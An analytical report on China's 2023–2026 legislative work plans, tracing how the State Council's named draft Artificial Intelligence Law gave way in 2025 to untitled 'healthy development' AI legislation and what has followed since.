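# China's 2025 legislative plans and the move from a named AI law to "healthy development" legislation

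## How do China's legislative plans work, and where did the AI law stand before 2025?

China has no single national law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI through general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and through narrower rules for particular uses such as recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and, since August 2023, generative AI. In 2023 and 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft Artificial Intelligence Law (人工智能法) in its yearly legislative work plan, which lists the laws and regulations it intends to work on. In 2025 it dropped that title and wrote only of advancing legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The change is less significant than it may appear, because the earlier entries meant less than many reports at the time supposed.

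### From a ministry to the legislature

China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), meets in full only once a year, for a short session in March. Its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC), meets about every two months and passes most national laws. Administrative regulations, which the State Council issues on its own authority, rank below laws, and the departmental rules of ministries and agencies rank below those regulations. Most of China's AI-specific rules are departmental rules.

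The State Council prepares most bills, and a ministry usually writes the first text. The State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the notice that carried its 2025 plan, describes the process. The ministry studies the subject, collects opinions and produces a draft for review (送审稿). It has to consult other departments if the draft affects their duties. It needs the consent of the responsible authorities if the draft would create licences, shift responsibilities between agencies, or offer subsidies or tax breaks. Before submitting the draft, the ministry is supposed to tell the Ministry of Justice whom it consulted and how it dealt with the main disagreements.

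The Ministry of Justice then reviews the draft. It can return a defective draft, and it can refer disputes between departments to a higher level so that they don't stall the bill for years. Once the State Council approves the text, it submits the bill to the NPCSC, which normally discusses it at three sessions before voting.

The public often doesn't see a bill until it reaches the NPCSC, so an unpublished bill may already be well advanced. In February 2025, for example, the NPCSC reviewed a revision of the Civil Aviation Law and released the draft for comment at the end of the same session, according to *February 2025*, an issue of a newsletter about the NPC (Changhao, 2025). Ministries sometimes publish drafts earlier, but that doesn't mean the bill will move quickly. The Ministry of Public Security published a draft Detention Centres Law in 2017 and, according to the same newsletter, was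 still preparing a draft for the State Council's review in 2024.

### Two yearly plans and their tiers

The State Council's plan covers the government's part of this process. Its General Office issues the plan after the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council approve it. The plan sorts bills into two tiers, whose Chinese labels differ by one word. The State Council "intends to submit" (拟提请) scheduled bills to the NPCSC. It is "preparing to submit" (预备提请) preparatory bills, but does not commit to doing so that year.

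The annex to the State Council's 2023 plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, also lists the two groups of bills differently. Each scheduled bill has a number and, in brackets, the name of the ministry or agency that drafts it. The preparatory bills follow in one long unnumbered sentence that names no drafters.

The NPCSC draws up its own annual plan for the bills it will review. The NPC Observer (2024), a website that follows the legislature, reports that the NPCSC's leadership, the Council of Chairpersons, gave the 2024 plan preliminary approval in December 2023 and settled the final text on 16 April 2024. The plan scheduled 39 projects for review, of which 16 were already before the legislature and 23 were new. It assigned the returning bills to particular sessions but set no timetable within the year for the new bills' first review. Xinhua's *China's national legislature releases legislative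 plan for 2023* (2023) reported a similar split for the year before, with 18 new bills and 17 returning ones.

The NPCSC's plan listed 23 "backup projects" after the scheduled projects, as its counterpart to the preparatory tier. NPC Observer expected most of them to become law eventually but thought them unlikely to reach the NPCSC in 2024. The plan's last category, which included AI, was subjects for research, some listed without a bill title. The NPCSC also has a five-year plan with its own priority levels.

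Neither yearly plan is binding. The State Council's 2023 plan listed the Social Assistance Law as a scheduled bill, to be drafted by the Ministry of Civil Affairs and the Ministry of Finance, and the bill was scheduled again in 2025 with the same drafters. The Energy Law, the Atomic Energy Law and a revision of the Anti-Money Laundering Law were also scheduled in 2023, but the NPCSC first reviewed them in April 2024.

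The preparatory tier is even looser, but many of its bills do advance. Of the 34 preparatory bills in the 2023 plan, ten, including the Foreign Trade Law and the Prison Law, had moved up to the scheduled tier by the 2025 plan, two of them under new titles. Another twelve, including the Telecommunications Law, were still preparatory under the same name. Several of the rest had advanced in the meantime, including amendments to the Accounting Law and the Statistics Law, which had their first NPCSC review in April 2024. A proposed Pharmacists Law does not appear in the published 2025 plan. A bill listed as preparatory in 2023 thus had roughly an even chance, or slightly better, of real progress within two years, but the listing indicated very little about whether it would advance in 2023 itself.

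A bill can also advance without being listed. The 2023 and 2025 plans both end with a category for projects that the Party leadership or the State Council may assign during the year, and in 2025 the State Council told departments to keep studying projects it had left off the list.

### The entries of 2023 and 2024

The State Council (2023) released its legislative plan for the year on 6 June 2023, a little over six months after the launch of ChatGPT. The plan scheduled 17 bills and listed another 34 as preparatory, including the draft Artificial Intelligence Law. The draft was twenty-fifth on the preparatory list, between a broadcasting law and the pharmacists law, and none of the three had a named drafter.

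Much of the press missed the distinction. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the State Council would submit a draft that year. Feng's *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (2023), a South China Morning Post report, counted the AI law among more than 50 measures up for review. That figure probably comes from adding the two tiers together (17 + 34 = 51). The business magazine Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) was more careful, reporting that the State Council was "preparing" a draft and that the timeline for review and a vote was unclear.

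The 2024 plan came out on 9 May, according to the State Council's *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024). The number of scheduled bills rose to 21, but the AI law was again not among them. It was a preparatory project for the second year in a row, as Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted. The revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, also on the 2023 preparatory list, did move up to the scheduled tier.

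The law firm Akin repeated the misreading in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), writing that under the 2024 plan the State Council would submit the draft to the NPCSC that year. The entry is dated 16 April, three weeks before the plan came out. A month earlier, Akin's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) had more accurately called the timetable for an AI law uncertain.

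Translation may explain some of the confusion. Wininger (2024), in *China’s State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, wrote that the draft AI law and a revision of the Trademark Law "are prepared to be submitted", which is easy to misread as "are ready". The Chinese phrase means that the plan for the year is to prepare them. The Trademark Law revision became a scheduled bill only in 2025.

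The known progress on drafting fits the lower tier. NPC delegates regularly propose laws. The legislature has not acted directly on such a proposal in decades, but its special committees ask the ministries for their views and report the answers at the end of the year. In 2023 a group of delegates proposed an AI law. *January 2024* (Changhao, 2024) summarised the committee's reply, which said that State Council agencies were doing preliminary research on questions such as privacy and tort liability. The committee hoped to see the law in a yearly NPCSC plan "when the conditions are ripe". By the end of 2024 the work had reached what the committee called a "framework draft". That is some progress, but still a long way from a bill that has passed Ministry of Justice review and gone to the NPCSC. In July 2024, after an NPCSC legislative official recommended a phased approach in a speech, the newsletter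 Geopolitechs expected no enactment for at least two or three years.

### Who was drafting the law?

The Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting, according to the same committee report as Changhao relayed it in early 2025. The State Council's plans don't specify who was. *China's AI legislation is advancing in an orderly manner, ministry says* (MLex, 2024) reported that the ministry had described the legislation that way in a public reply to one of China's minor political parties in August 2024. Geopolitechs had described the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission as the body responsible for drafting, but the committee's account deserves more weight because it is later and comes from inside the legislature. According to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, the committees' reports for 2025 had no meaningful update on the law.

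No available source names the Ministry of Justice as the drafter of the AI law. Its only documented role is the general one it has in every government bill. Under the 2025 plan, it coordinates the whole programme and may, "where necessary" (必要时), organise the drafting of major projects that are urgent and matter greatly to the Party leadership. Nothing on the public record shows that it has done so for AI. The ministry was the drafter of only one scheduled bill in 2023, the Arbitration Law revision, and one in 2025, the Prison Law revision.

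Two official statements from 2026 connect the Ministry of Justice with AI legislation. In March, the Minister of Justice, He Rong, told reporters that China would speed up research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). In May, a vice minister, Wu Zeng, promised faster work on comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI, according to Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026). MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026), which covered the same press conference, called the ministry the State Council's "legal affairs arm". Officials in that position would be expected to speak about any large bill on the government's programme, regardless of who was drafting it, so the statements are weak evidence that responsibility for drafting has changed.

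The government has never published any draft of the law, including the framework draft. Scholars wrote the two "AI laws" that circulate in English translation. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released the first in August 2023, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) carries the label "unofficial scholars' draft". It would create a National AI Office and require a permit to develop or provide AI products and services on a "negative list"; those off the list would need only a filing. A second version followed in April 2024. The other text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is dated March 2024 and came from a group drawn from six universities and a state research institute for information technology. It would let developers train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment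 under certain conditions. The note above its English translation misleadingly describes it as a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI law; the Chinese title marks it as a scholars' proposal (学者建议稿). Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the academy's model centralised and precautionary, and the other text more flexible, with tiered obligations. People from both drafting groups contributed to a journal forum, *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose editors noted that the aims, structure and specific rules of an AI law were all still in dispute. Such drafts can shape an official bill or have no effect on it. Webster and Zhou, in *Forum*, recall that scholars delivered a draft law on personal information in 2005 at the request of a government office. The official effort then stalled for years, and the law that took effect in 2021 contained little of the scholars' text.

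## What exactly changed in the 2025 plans?

In May 2025 the State Council removed the draft Artificial Intelligence Law from its list of preparatory bills and wrote one sentence about AI legislation instead. The NPCSC's plan changed very little. The NPCSC had used the "healthy development" wording since September 2023, and it named no AI law in its five-year plan or in its annual plans for 2024 and 2025.

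| Year | State Council | NPCSC |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 人工智能法草案, "draft Artificial Intelligence Law", a preparatory bill | Annual plan (May): no AI law among the new laws on the preparatory list. Five-year plan (September): 推进科技创新和人工智能健康发展, "advance scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence" |
| 2024 | 人工智能法, "Artificial Intelligence Law", again a preparatory bill | 网络治理和人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目, "legislative projects on internet governance, the healthy development of AI" and similar matters, at the end of the preparatory list |
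| 2025 | 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI", outside the lists of bills and regulations | 治理网络违法行为和人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目, "legislative projects on dealing with unlawful online conduct, the healthy development of AI" and similar matters, at the end of the preparatory list |

### The State Council's sentence

The State Council's General Office signed the notice containing the plan on 4 May 2025 and released it on 14 May. The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025), mentioned the financial law, the Food Safety Law and several other projects but not AI, so readers had to check the Chinese text to find out what had happened to the AI law.

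The body of that text describes the year's projects under seven themes, and the annex sorts the same projects into lists. In the annex, the State Council listed 16 scheduled bills, 25 preparatory bills, 30 administrative regulations that it intended to issue or revise during the year, and 47 more regulations in preparation. None of these 118 titles mentions AI. The closest are two of the regulations in preparation, one on cybersecurity protection levels and one revising the rules for internet information services.

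AI appears only in the body, where the last sentence of the paragraph on science, education and culture reads "推进人工智能健康发展立法工作" ("advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI"). The same paragraph covers a revision of the Trademark Law, a regulation to promote reading, and preparatory bills on teachers, broadcasting and cultural heritage. The AI law probably belonged to this theme before 2025 too. The State Council's 2023 annex listed it just after the bills on teachers and broadcasting, and in 2025, at least, the annex lists preparatory bills in the same order as the body.

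For every other project in the paragraph, the State Council gave a title and one of a few set verbs, such as "submit" or "prepare to submit" for a bill and "enact" (制定) or "revise" (修订) for a regulation. These verbs show how far along a project is supposed to be. The AI sentence gives no title. Its verb, "advance" (推进), doesn't correspond to any stage of the process, and its object is "legislative work" (立法工作).

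Because the plan gives no title for the AI legislation, readers can't tell whether the State Council meant a single AI law, a regulation, or amendments to several existing laws. The Chinese word for legislation, 立法, doesn't settle the question, because the State Council uses it in this plan for both bills and its own administrative regulations. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council endorsed "package" amendments (打包) for reforms that affect many statutes at once, and trial authorisations where conditions are not yet ready for a law, but it did not connect either method with AI.

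Like the 2023 and 2024 entries, the sentence gives no drafter or date. In 2025, the title disappeared, and with it the statement that the government was preparing a bill for the NPCSC.

Outbound investment is the only other subject in the plan handled this way. In the paragraph on foreign-related law, the State Council wrote 推进对外投资立法, "advance legislation on outbound investment", again with no title and no entry in the annex. The form is rare enough that the State Council probably chose it deliberately.

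The State Council gave no rule for comparing the sentence on AI legislation with a place on the preparatory list, so it is hard to say how the two rank. The sentence does seem to rank above being left out of the plan, because omitted projects were only to be studied further, while the plan called for AI legislation to move forward.

The published notice carries the remark 本文有删减, meaning that the government cut some of the text before release, so an AI entry could have been removed. The numbered lists of scheduled bills and regulations match the totals in their headings, but the preparatory projects are not numbered, so readers could not tell if a title had been removed there. A hidden AI entry is still unlikely, because the government had published the same entry in the two previous years and would have had little reason to conceal it while printing a sentence on the same subject.

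### The legislature's wording since 2023

The legislature released its 2023 annual plan on 29 May 2023, about a week before the State Council first listed the AI law. NPC Observer's *China’s National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) counts 25 preparatory projects in the plan and names the ten new laws among them. These include laws on telecommunications, cybercrime and pharmacists, but none on AI.

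The phrase "healthy development of artificial intelligence" appeared on 7 September 2023 in the NPCSC's five-year legislative plan, which runs to 2028. Like its predecessors, the plan needed the approval of the Party's central leadership. The bilingual text from NPC Observer (2023) has three categories: 79 bills that the NPCSC considers relatively ripe and plans to take up during its term (Category I), 51 bills that need more work (Category II), and about a dozen subjects that need more study (Category III). None of the 130 titled bills in Categories I and II is an AI law. AI appears in a paragraph at the end of Category I, together with national security, defence, regional development and other priorities of the Party leadership. If any of these priorities requires the NPCSC to make, amend, repeal or interpret a law, or to adopt a decision, the NPCSC will schedule the matter "at the appropriate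 time" (适时).

This was a promotion for AI, which had been in Category III of the previous five-year plan. According to NPC Observer (2023), the NPCSC raised five subjects from that category in 2023. Four became bills with formal titles, such as the Territorial Spatial Planning Law and the Social Credit Development Law, but AI did not. The NPCSC did not use the title "Artificial Intelligence Law", even though the State Council had listed a draft law by that name in its own plan only three months earlier.

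NPC Observer concluded that AI legislation would have the same priority as any other Category I project, but that the legislature might not consider an AI law at all. A similar paragraph in the previous five-year plan covered defence and national security, among other areas, and the legislature went on to pass a fair number of bills on those two. The previous two legislatures reviewed an average of about 75 per cent of their Category I projects, but that figure is less informative here because it describes named bills, and there was no named AI bill.

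AI moved into the preparatory list in the NPCSC's annual plan for 2024. The list begins with titled bills and ends with four untitled subjects: a comprehensive law on finance, the fiscal and tax system, internet governance, and the healthy development of AI. NPC Observer's English summary separates these subjects from the titled "backup projects", but the Chinese text includes both in the same sentence under the heading 预备审议项目 (preparatory projects for review).

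The sentence ends with an instruction for the whole list: the "bodies concerned" (有关方面) are to carry out research and drafting promptly, and the NPCSC will arrange review as circumstances allow (视情安排审议). AI legislation thus had the same formal status as the Telecommunications Law or the revision of the Teachers Law, although the plan did not name the AI law or specify whether there would be only one.

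### From the March 2025 work report to the May plan

The NPCSC gave an early indication of its 2025 agenda in its annual work report, which its chairman, Zhao Leji, delivered to the full NPC on 8 March. The China Daily report *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* (Cao, 2025) led with the NPCSC's promise to "intensify research" on AI legislation and mentioned further down its plan to deliberate on 34 bills. None of the 34 was an AI bill, though the headline could suggest otherwise. *March 2025* (Changhao, 2025) reproduces the passage, which first lists the 34 bills by title. In a separate sentence after the list, the NPCSC promises only more research on AI, the digital economy, big data, autonomous driving, the low-altitude economy (commercial drones and other low-flying aircraft) and aerospace.

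MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) interpreted the sentence as a sign of caution about comprehensive AI legislation. That is a fair description of the NPCSC's position, but the NPCSC was already cautious before March 2025. It had never gone beyond research and early drafting on AI, and its 2024 annual plan put AI at the end of the preparatory list.

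The NPCSC's 2025 plan kept AI in that place. The Council of Chairpersons, the NPCSC's leadership, approved the plan in principle on 13 December 2024, before the work report, and revised it on 18 April 2025, after the report. The number of bills scheduled for review rose from 34 in the report to 37. The three additions were amendments to the law on NPC delegates, which had already passed in March, and revisions of the laws on bidding and on the central bank. The preparatory list has ten new laws and twelve revisions with titles, followed by three untitled subjects: the fiscal and tax system, unlawful online conduct, and the healthy development of AI. The instruction to research and draft has the same wording as in 2024.

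The differences from the year before are small. "Internet governance" became "dealing with unlawful online conduct" (治理网络违法行为), which is narrower. The comprehensive law on finance left the group because it had become a titled bill, the Finance Law (金融法), which the NPCSC now scheduled for a first review. A subject without a title can therefore become a scheduled bill within a year. The wording on AI did not change, while 12 of the 22 titled preparatory bills in the 2024 plan moved up to the scheduled part of the 2025 plan. The NPCSC had already begun to review three of those 12, on national parks, fisheries and maritime commerce.

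### Only the State Council changed course

The State Council and the NPCSC both released their 2025 plans on 14 May (for the NPCSC's plan, see Changhao, *May 2025*, 2025). Both plans contained the words 人工智能健康发展 ("healthy development of artificial intelligence"). The State Council had replaced its own wording, which named an AI law, with a phrase the NPCSC had been using for 20 months. The NPCSC had no named AI law to drop, although accounts of the episode often say that the two bodies dropped the law together.

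In 2023 and 2024, the State Council's plans were more specific about AI than the NPCSC's, so a reader who followed only the State Council's plans could easily have thought that the whole system had settled on a single statute. The two bodies' plans often differ. Even in 2025, five of the 16 bills that the State Council intended to submit that year, including the revisions of the Trademark Law and the Water Law, were only preparatory projects for the NPCSC.

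The two 2025 texts still differ. The NPCSC referred to legislative "projects" (项目), kept them on its preparatory list and told the bodies concerned to start drafting. The State Council referred only to legislative "work" and did not put AI on any list. The State Council's wording moved closer to the NPCSC's but ended up vaguer.

Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), a briefing from a firm that follows Chinese policy, reported the day after the release that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". This is accurate for the NPCSC's plan but understates the change in the State Council's plan, which no longer listed the law's title.

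## Did the new wording mean that the AI law had been shelved?

The law had probably not been shelved, if that means China had given up on a general AI law. The State Council stopped saying that it was preparing one, and no known official statement explains why. Commentators have offered three readings: China abandoned the law in favour of targeted rules, the law failed to advance, or the government postponed it until it had tried narrower rules. Postponement fits the evidence best, but it doesn't explain the timing, because a legislative official had described that approach ten months before the law's title disappeared.

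### Abandoned, stalled or postponed

The argument that China abandoned the AI law rests mostly on what it did after May 2025. *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, an overview from the legal directory Chambers, contrasts earlier plans for a standalone law with recent work, which it says has "pivoted" towards healthy development within the existing legal system. Its examples include rules on facial recognition and on labelling AI-generated content. However, the overview also says that China is exploring "systematic, unified legislative solutions for AI", which is hard to reconcile with the law having been abandoned.

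Werner (2025) makes a similar claim in a company blog post, *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*. A November update to the post says that China had "instead" moved to fit AI regulation into its cybersecurity framework, and cites the October 2025 amendment of the Cybersecurity Law. The amendment is thin evidence for this, since it added a single article on AI, which a spokesman for the legislature called a provision of principle (原则性规定), according to CCTV News in *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). The spokesman's summary of the article mentions support for research and infrastructure, ethical norms and risk monitoring, but not who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

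Chinese officials do not treat narrow rules and a general law as alternatives, though both accounts do. At a May 2026 press conference, Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation and also praised "small, fast and nimble" (小快灵) lawmaking, meaning short instruments that deal with one problem quickly. In CCTV News's report, he makes both points without suggesting that they conflict.

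The day after the 2025 plan came out, Trivium China took the more modest view that the "upcoming" law "did not advance on the priority ladder", which assumes that the law was still on its way. The drafting record supports this. The science ministry had a framework draft by the end of 2024, and the legislature's committees had nothing meaningful to add a year later. But this reading leaves out the State Council's choice to rewrite the entry instead of repeating it, as it did for the Telecommunications Law, which was no closer to the legislature.

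The legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made the argument for postponement in a Legal Daily interview, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), published on 3 July 2026. Zhi describes China's path as making rules for separate fields first, then a unified AI law when conditions are ripe, and gives three reasons for it:

- Short, targeted rules have already worked against specific problems, so regulators have experience with them.
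- AI has very different uses in different industries. Rules for each field can be precise, while a general law that tries to cover everything may end up as empty principles.
- Court cases, local legislation and legislative experiments can supply material for a later national law.

Zhi gives no date for the unified law. He thinks the timing depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the current rules work in practice. For the next three to five years, he would focus on gaps such as the lawful use of training data and how to divide liability among developers, providers and users. He would also move requirements such as algorithm filing and safety assessment out of departmental rules and into higher-ranking legislation "at the appropriate time" (适时).

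This is the most developed of the three readings, but Zhi is not an official. He was speaking 14 months after the State Council changed its wording, and he doesn't discuss why it did so. Scholars also don't all want the same kind of law. In the same interview Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University Law School, says that AI legislation should concentrate on a top-level framework that sets out which values and interests the whole industry must attend to, and which bodies decide which questions by what procedure. Such a law would depend less on settled knowledge of the technology than Zhi's conditions imply, although Dai doesn't say when China should pass it.

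### What happened to other bills that disappeared

Comparing the State Council's 2023 and 2025 plans gives a rough idea of what it means when a bill is removed. Of the 34 preparatory bills in the 2023 plan, 23 were still somewhere in the 2025 plan, counting those with new titles. Most of the other 11 had moved forward. The NPCSC's 2025 plan scheduled six of them for review, including the Civil Aviation Law revision and the Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law, and two more, on accounting and statistics, had reached the legislature in 2024. The government had presumably dropped these eight because it had finished its part of the work.

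The Trademark Law caused some similar confusion in 2026. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), which translates the annex to that year's plan, first noted that the law was missing. A correction then added that the legislature's plan included it. The NPCSC's 2026 plan lists it among the 15 bills whose review was to continue.

The AI law was one of three bills on the 2023 preparatory list that had disappeared by 2025 without going to the legislature. The others were the Pharmacists Law and an amendment to the law on quarantine for animals and plants crossing the border. The Pharmacists Law returned to the list in 2026, but the quarantine amendment did not, and neither did the AI law, at least under its old title. Three cases are far too few for a forecast, but they show that a removed bill can return. The NPCSC also had the Pharmacists Law on its preparatory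 list in 2023, left it off in 2025 and restored it in 2026.

Bill titles continued to disappear from the plans after 2025. Of that year's 25 preparatory bills, seven moved up to the scheduled tier in 2026 and 15 stayed where they were. The other three, on petitions to the authorities, the cultural industries and historical heritage, are on neither body's list of bills for 2026. Losing a title is therefore uncommon, at about one preparatory bill in ten from one of these plans to the next, but it is not unique to the AI law. The AI law stood out in 2025 because the State Council put a sentence in its place, though the Pharmacists Law came back without one.

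Ministries also work on bills that are not in the annual plans. The Ministry of Public Security was drafting a Detention Centres Law in 2024, although the State Council did not list the bill in 2023 or 2025 and only made it a preparatory bill in 2026. Changhao reported that an NPC committee and 18 agencies started drafting a Digital Economy Promotion Law in May 2024, yet neither the NPC nor the State Council included it in their 2025 lists. The State Council's instruction that departments should keep studying unlisted projects therefore reflected real work on at least some of them.

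| Project | State Council plan, 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Law | Preparatory bill | No title; a sentence on AI legislation | No title; a passage on AI legislation |
| Pharmacists Law | Preparatory bill | Absent | Preparatory bill |
| Animal and plant quarantine amendment | Preparatory bill | Absent | Absent |
| Detention Centres Law | Not on the lists | Not on the lists | Preparatory bill |
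| Outbound investment | Not on the lists | No title; a sentence on legislation | Scheduled administrative regulation |

Outbound investment is the closest comparison with AI because it was the only other subject on which the 2025 plan promised legislation without giving a title. The 2026 annex, in China IP Law Update's translation, lists Regulations of the State Council on Outward Investment fourth among the 24 regulations to be issued or revised that year. The drafters are the justice and commerce ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The untitled promise therefore reflected real work, but on an administrative regulation rather than a bill for the legislature.

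AI legislation could go the same way. One reason to doubt this is that the NPCSC had AI on its own preparatory list in 2025 but no entry for outbound investment. Some of the AI work was evidently meant for the legislature, though it might consist of amendments to existing laws.

### What officials said

The fullest official account of how China intended to legislate on AI predates the new wording. Wang Hongyu, who heads the research office of the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission, the legislature's professional legal staff, gave it at an internet law conference in Beijing on 11 July 2024. According to the summary by Geopolitechs, whose author recorded the speech, Wang wanted lawmakers to start with existing law. Legislative or judicial interpretation could settle some pressing questions, such as whether developers may use copyrighted works to train large models. Local governments or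 the State Council could be authorised to make rules for particular uses, as they had been for connected vehicles. For urgent industry problems that existing law could not solve, Wang favoured amendments or "small, fast and nimble" legislation, a phrase Zhi and Wu also used two years later.

Wang said a general law should deal with basic questions common to the whole field and had to fit with the existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. He did not argue against having such a law. Two months before the speech, the State Council had listed the AI law as a preparatory bill for the second time. A named law and a phased approach therefore existed side by side for most of a year, and the State Council could try narrower rules first without dropping the title.

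Wang spoke on the subject again in April 2026. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reports that he signalled new priorities while keeping to earlier policy thinking. If the 2025 wording had marked a decision against an AI law, a legislative official would have had little reason to discuss how to approach one a year later. However, both speeches came from the legislature's side, and the State Council had made the change in wording.

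On 17 June 2025, a month after the two plans came out, Legal Daily ran a front-page report on several NPC delegates who had proposed an AI law, as Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law* (2025) noted. Some English-language accounts presented these proposals as an act of the legislature. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) attributed the motion to the NPCSC, and Werner's headline said the NPC itself was proposing the law. Delegates submit such bills at the annual session in March, so the proposals were probably older than the May plans and don't show how the delegates took the new wording. The front-page coverage does suggest that an AI law had not become an unwelcome topic.

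According to Changhao, the NPC's science and education committee promised at the end of 2024 to urge the responsible bodies to speed up drafting. The committee was replying to a proposal from delegates that stressed state secrets and AI-assisted espionage. Changhao found no meaningful update on the AI law in the committees' reports for 2025.

These reports record when agencies think a law is premature. In 2025, delegates also proposed a law to promote the low-altitude economy. Regulators agreed "in principle" but objected that the sector was still in transition and that other countries offered no mature experience to draw on. They preferred to make rules for urgent needs first, and the committee agreed. Changhao read this as a polite way of saying that a comprehensive statute would be premature. A similar answer on the AI law, which a ministry had been drafting a year earlier, would have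 been significant news, but the reports contain none. This is modest evidence that the law had not been abandoned, though the same absence would be expected if the drafting had stalled.

### Why might the State Council have dropped the title?

Officials and scholars have given reasons for legislating slowly on AI, but none has publicly connected those reasons to the removal of the AI law's title in May 2025. That connection is an inference, and several versions of it are hard to reconcile with the dates.

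The most familiar explanation is the speed of technical change. Zhi's conditions for a unified law depend on it, and regulators made a similar argument about low-altitude aircraft. It can explain why the bill never left the preparatory tier. But AI was also changing quickly in 2023 and 2024, when the State Council listed the law, so the pace of change can explain the removal only if the government saw it differently by 2025, and no source documents such a shift.

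Disagreement over the law's scope has the same weakness as an explanation, since scholars were already divided in 2024, when the law was still on the State Council's list. The editors of the journal forum by Yang and colleagues wrote that speeding up AI legislation had become the mainstream view among academics, so the dispute was mainly about what the law should contain. Ministries may well have disagreed too, since departments have to be consulted on a draft, but there is no public record of it. An unresolved dispute would fit the lack of news about the framework draft in 2025, but so would a lack of urgency.

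Economic priorities have better support in official statements. Wang warned in 2024 that too much concern for safety could hold the technology back, and said that "not developing" was the greatest insecurity. He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, an early law on road vehicles, as an example of how regulation can damage a new industry. But a government that wants growth may also want an AI law. Zhi thinks legislation should guarantee investment in research and give companies room to experiment, and according to Digital Policy Alert, the law proposed by delegates in 2025 was meant to support innovation with state funding. The priority given to growth is probably a better guide to what an eventual law would contain than to whether there will be one.

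In March 2025 MLex linked the legislature's caution to industry calls for growth and to technological competition with the United States. Two months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled leading American systems. DeepSeek's success cannot have persuaded the NPCSC to leave AI companies alone, because the NPCSC's leadership had approved the 2025 plan in principle the month before the release, and the "healthy development" wording was older still.

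The State Council's plan dates from May 2025, so DeepSeek could have influenced it, but no available source shows that it did. Officials were thinking about rivalry with the US well before then. Wang repeatedly referred to "major power competition" in July 2024, while the AI law was still on the State Council's list.

The State Council may simply have been matching its language to the legislature's. The Party's central leadership had approved the NPCSC's five-year plan, which contained the phrase, and using the same phrase would have committed the government to less while its draft was at an early stage. This explains the wording better than DeepSeek does. It doesn't explain why the State Council listed the named law again in May 2024, eight months after the five-year plan came out, and waited another year to change the entry.

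## What has happened to the AI law since the 2025 plans?

By early December 2026 China still had no AI law, and the government had not published a draft. Meanwhile, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law and took up rules for self-driving cars, while ministries and cities wrote narrower rules. Officials began to speak more definitely about a general law. The State Council called for "comprehensive" legislation in May 2026, and the state planning agency spoke of an "AI law" in July, but neither body put a titled AI bill on a legislative plan.

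### Legislation without an AI law

The NPCSC passed the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the first paragraph of Article 20, the new provision on AI, the state supports basic research and the development of key technologies such as algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The stated aim is to promote the use and "healthy development" (健康发展) of AI, the same phrase as in the legislative plans. The second paragraph is about using AI to improve cybersecurity.

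Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law creates few direct duties because all of its commitments belong to the state. It does not define AI or instruct developers or providers. It sits in the law's chapter on support and promotion, and the penalties later in the law are for breaches of other articles. A company that runs an online AI service has duties under the law as a network operator, just as it did before the amendment.

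In his annual report to the full NPC in March 2026, the NPCSC's chairman said the revision concerned legal accountability, data security and personal information, and did not mention AI (Zhao (2026), in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*). By contrast, Zhi Zhenfeng called the AI provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI in his interview with Legal Daily. The provisions give regulators a statutory mandate to supervise AI risks, which may help them justify new rules, but they don't specify what those rules should contain.

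The NPCSC's leadership approved the 2026 legislative plan in principle on 24 December 2025, two months after the Cybersecurity Law amendment passed, and kept the healthy development of AI on the preparatory list. The NPCSC evidently did not treat the amendment as a substitute for preparing broader AI legislation.

The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law will probably matter more in practice, at least for one use of AI. The draft would set up a road-safety regime for self-driving cars, and it also deals with drunk driving. The Minister of Justice, He Rong, presented it to the NPCSC on the State Council's behalf on 25 August 2026, according to People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026). This was about three and a half months after the State Council made the revision a scheduled bill in May, with the Ministry of Public Security as drafter. Two more rounds of discussion would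 normally follow.

Most of the specific duties on AI companies still come from departmental rules. Since September 2025, for example, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both visible marks and hidden data in the file. Four agencies issued the labelling rules in March 2025, two months before the State Council stopped listing the AI law.

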